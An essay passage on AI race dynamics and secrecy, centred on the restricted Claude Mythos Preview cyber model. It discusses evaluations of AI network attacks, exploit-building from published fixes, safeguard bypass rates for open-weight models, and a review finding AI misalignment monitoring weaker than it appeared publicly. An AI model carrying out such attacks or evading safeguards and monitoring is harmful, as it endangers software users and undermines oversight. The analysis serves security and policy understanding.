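The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were above 10, racing would be each country's better choice whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep the payoff low because the winner might start a war, lose control of its AI or destroy its own democracy. Fast copying lowers it further, since a lead that rivals can steal is worth little. Aschenbrenner thinks the payoff is enormous and that a country could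 break an agreement too easily, so he considers a treaty fanciful.

Their choice between successful espionage and war leaves out many cases in between. A rival might be a few months behind, steal some methods and expect to catch up, which is closer to China's position in 2026 than either extreme. Such a rival has less reason to attack, but only while it believes it can catch up, and faster progress by the leader would make a lag of a few months harder to tolerate.

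## Whether secrecy makes AI safer, and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic used its lead to delay the spread of a dangerous skill. It announced that it would not offer the public Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps with less care, and wanted defenders to get started first.

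Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement.

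In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), Simon Willison wrote that the restriction was justified because the software industry needed time to prepare. A critic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* said it "smells overhyped" and complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate.

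### How big the jump was

A few outsiders could evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that it was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

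A hacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in or do damage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines these skills separately. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploit-building, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months indicates a real jump of uncertain size.

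Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Twenty-one major organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, after its maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI tools on it.

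A start-up called AISLE also claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. That is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check its reports.

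If Epoch AI is right, the restriction mostly kept a powerful tool for building exploits away from attackers. If someone had paid for it, defenders could have started much of their own work earlier with older models.

### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and for a while people disagreed about whether it had caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was about as good as the earlier version, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

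The table counts from the announcement on 7 April.

| Event in 2026 | Time since 7 April | How the model compares with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, April | Under a month | Level with the early version only |
| Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 2.1 months | Comparable, but with safeguards |
| Zhipu releases GLM-5.3 with open weights, August | 4 to 5 months | Can build complete exploits, but may be weaker |
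| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 6.9 months | At least level at attacking simulated networks |

In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived", but they didn't show that GLM-5.3 was fully equal to Mythos Preview. On the cyber index that Barry used, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counted back from his October article, that is around the time of the Mythos announcement, but counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it is before the announcement.

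The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a June successor to Mythos Preview that Epoch AI considers modestly stronger. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack on a small, hardened network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These are small samples, and AISI didn't test exploit-building, the skill in which Mythos Preview stood out most.

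Commercial tests showed Anthropic with a longer lead over its closed rivals. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports that an index by the consultancy Booz Allen gave Claude Mythos 80 points, compared with 49 for Grok 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Booz Allen expected most of the 17 other models it tested to reach Mythos's level within six months. It also found that Claude Sonnet, which scored 13 points on its own, could rival Mythos when directed by attack software. Attackers may therefore not need to wait for a better model.

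The restriction provided about two months before the public could use a comparable model, and four to seven months before anyone could download one without the developer's safeguards. AISI describes this second interval as preparation time for defenders. Another such interval has already begun, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models can break into a hardened simulated network that both K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to breach. AISI expects open-weight models to match the skills of today's most advanced closed models during 2027.

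### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic says trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws through Project Glasswing. Fixing them has gone much more slowly, at least in the open-source projects covered by Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger for 22 May, quoted in a message on the security site Openwall (2026), lists 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 known to be fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a November count by the security firm VulnCheck of 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported.

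In about six months, the number reported rose by nearly 3,500 and the number fixed rose by 120. At that rate of 20 fixes a month, clearing the backlog would take about 20 years.

The situation is probably better than the ledger indicates. The ledger leaves out fixes that Glasswing partners made to their own products, and Epoch AI's figures suggest there were many. Anthropic may also learn late, or not at all, that a maintainer has fixed something. Some reports were wrong or duplicates and needed no fix. VulnCheck counted more withdrawn and duplicate findings in the ledger than fixed ones, and doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were genuine.

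Even so, progress depended on how fast people could check and fix the flaws. Anthropic has people check each finding before reporting it, and called this the slowest step. VulnCheck counted 23,019 candidate flaws at an earlier stage, more than 21,000 of which Anthropic had not yet dealt with. Volunteers who maintain a program in their spare time then have to understand each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything. Restricting the model gave them more time but didn't add people to help, and $4 million in donations is very little compared with $100 million of credits for finding more flaws.

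Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the time between a fix being published and reaching users the "patch gap". GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks during that gap. An attack could steal a user's files and saved passwords as soon as a web page loaded, without any clicks. Open-weight models therefore make slow updates more dangerous, and a programme that produces thousands of fixes also shows attackers where to look for thousands of flaws.

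### The attacks since September

CyberScoop reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

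The timing fits the idea that the restriction worked until an open-weight model caught up. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and the rise began the next month. In an August episode of the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck said that far more flaws were being recorded than before, but that the number attackers actually used wasn't growing. He took this as a sign of hype, but a successful delay would produce the same pattern.

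Other evidence makes the connection doubtful. Attackers who use familiar methods against badly protected companies don't need a model as good as Mythos Preview. Some of them used closed models, which shows that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't stop criminals from using it. They may also just have needed the summer to build their tools.

In October, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that some saw it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. His own best guess was that work behind the scenes to repair the internet had sped up. A wave of disclosures could mean that defenders are winning or losing, depending on whether they or attackers found the flaws first.

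The restriction probably did delay some misuse, since a model that was good at building exploits and had no safeguards would have been useful to criminals in April. But nobody can observe how many attacks an unrestricted release would have caused. The open-source world also made poor use of the delay.

### Should rivals know who is ahead?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but publicly described what it could do. Game theorists have asked whether a race is safer when the competitors don't know one another's abilities. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a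 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the safety level that the winner chooses when every team makes its best reply to the others. The number of teams is n, and any result above 1 counts as 1. The last column shows an example with two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

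| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ ÷ (n × e) | 0% |
| Only their own | own capability ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e) | 33% |
| Everyone's | lead over the second team ÷ e | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1 in the example, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and disaster is 90% likely. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the 42% risk of disaster to 23%.

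The safest row is also the least realistic, because AI companies know roughly how good their own models are. The practical choice is between the second and third rows, and which is safer depends on the model's parameters. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. The model therefore gives weaker support for secrecy about capabilities than one might expect from its best-known result, that more information makes a race more dangerous.

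Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the same three situations in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins, so that better performance only makes victory more likely. How much more likely depends on how *decisive* the race is. Economists often write this as

chance of winning = a^r ÷ (a^r + b^r)

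where a and b are the two sides' performance and r is the decisiveness. A side that is 10% ahead wins 52% of the time if r is 1, and 72% of the time if r is 10.

They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then increases the chance of winning by more. Revealing capabilities can let rivals relax if the gap between them is wide, since the leader is secure and the follower has little to gain from a gamble. But if they turn out to be nearly level, it leads them to cut safety to get ahead.

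AI companies in 2026 look more like the second case. The best American laboratories are often only weeks apart, and they can see this from public benchmarks. But a company that comes second can still sell its model to millions of people, so winning has so far been much less decisive than in *Racing to the Precipice*. The race would become more dangerous if the companies came to believe that the first to automate AI research would win everything.

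Both models assume that more safety means less speed or performance, which isn't always true. For example, a company will lose sales if its AI deletes customers' files. Both models also treat capability as fixed, so rivals can't copy one another. Copying would shrink the leader's advantage, and in the third row of the table a smaller lead means less safety. This is an argument for keeping methods secret, even if everyone knows who is ahead.

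In a related argument, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) says that openness is mostly beneficial in the short term because more people get to use the technology. In the longer term, Bostrom argues, sharing code and scientific results could make the race so close that no leader can slow down for safety measures. He is less sure about sharing information on capabilities, but thinks openness about safety techniques and developers' goals is probably good in both the short and long term.

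A lead makes this kind of safety possible, but the leader still has to choose it. Anthropic used part of its lead to develop safeguards that would let it sell a model like Mythos Preview to the public. In Anthropic's own tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never succeeded against protected Claude models. But Anthropic also kept building stronger models, and did so faster than before.

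### Weights, capabilities, methods and safety findings

The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights of a dangerous model. Once they are public, the developer can't recall them or force every user to keep the safeguards. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so nobody had to remove its safeguards, and each successful attack cost about $42. Secret weights do hinder safety research, some of which requires access to the weights, including work by one of AISI's teams. Researchers can do much of this work on slightly older open-weight models, but those may not show problems that appear first in the most advanced models.

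Withholding a model also concentrates power in whoever has it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief, calls Glasswing a "differential access program" limited to a few major technology companies. That is a little unfair, since the 40 or so other organisations also had access, but Anthropic still chose who could defend themselves with its best model, and a small hospital or a foreign bank was unlikely to be on the list. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. This spreads the benefit more widely, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Rivals' progress limits this power. A seven-month advantage in hacking is much less worrying than a permanent one, although it would matter more if progress were faster.

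Hiding capabilities is harder to justify. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview's skills secret, software companies would have had no reason to hurry, and governments would have had no warning. Rivals did learn from the announcement that such a model was possible, which can be valuable information, as it was with o1. In this case it probably did Anthropic little harm, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 too soon afterwards to have built it in response.

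Secrecy about methods can slow rivals, as Fermi's withheld graphite results may have slowed Germany in 1940. It can also hide danger from people outside an AI company. Readers can see METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, but Anthropic's redactions keep them from checking most of the evidence behind it. METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

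An earlier case shows that redactions can make a company look safer than it is. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* considered Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

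Anthropic can reasonably reply that it showed METR the evidence. Letting an independent reviewer see everything and publish its conclusions keeps the methods secret while still revealing some of the danger, and it is clearly better than showing nobody. But it works only while the company keeps granting access, and the public has to rely on very few reviewers.

Safety findings are usually worth sharing, even with competitors. A safety technique that Anthropic keeps to itself protects only Anthropic's models, but any developer's model could cause a disaster. Unrepaired software flaws are an exception. For many of those, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can confirm that it had them when it published the hash. Developers could do the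 same for other findings they want to keep secret at first, such as a dangerous test result.

Moonshot shared a safety finding of its own when it released K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3, released three months earlier, had solved 33.3%. Removing the data took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, probably because most of the skill comes from being good at programming. Other open-weight developers now know not to rely on this method alone.
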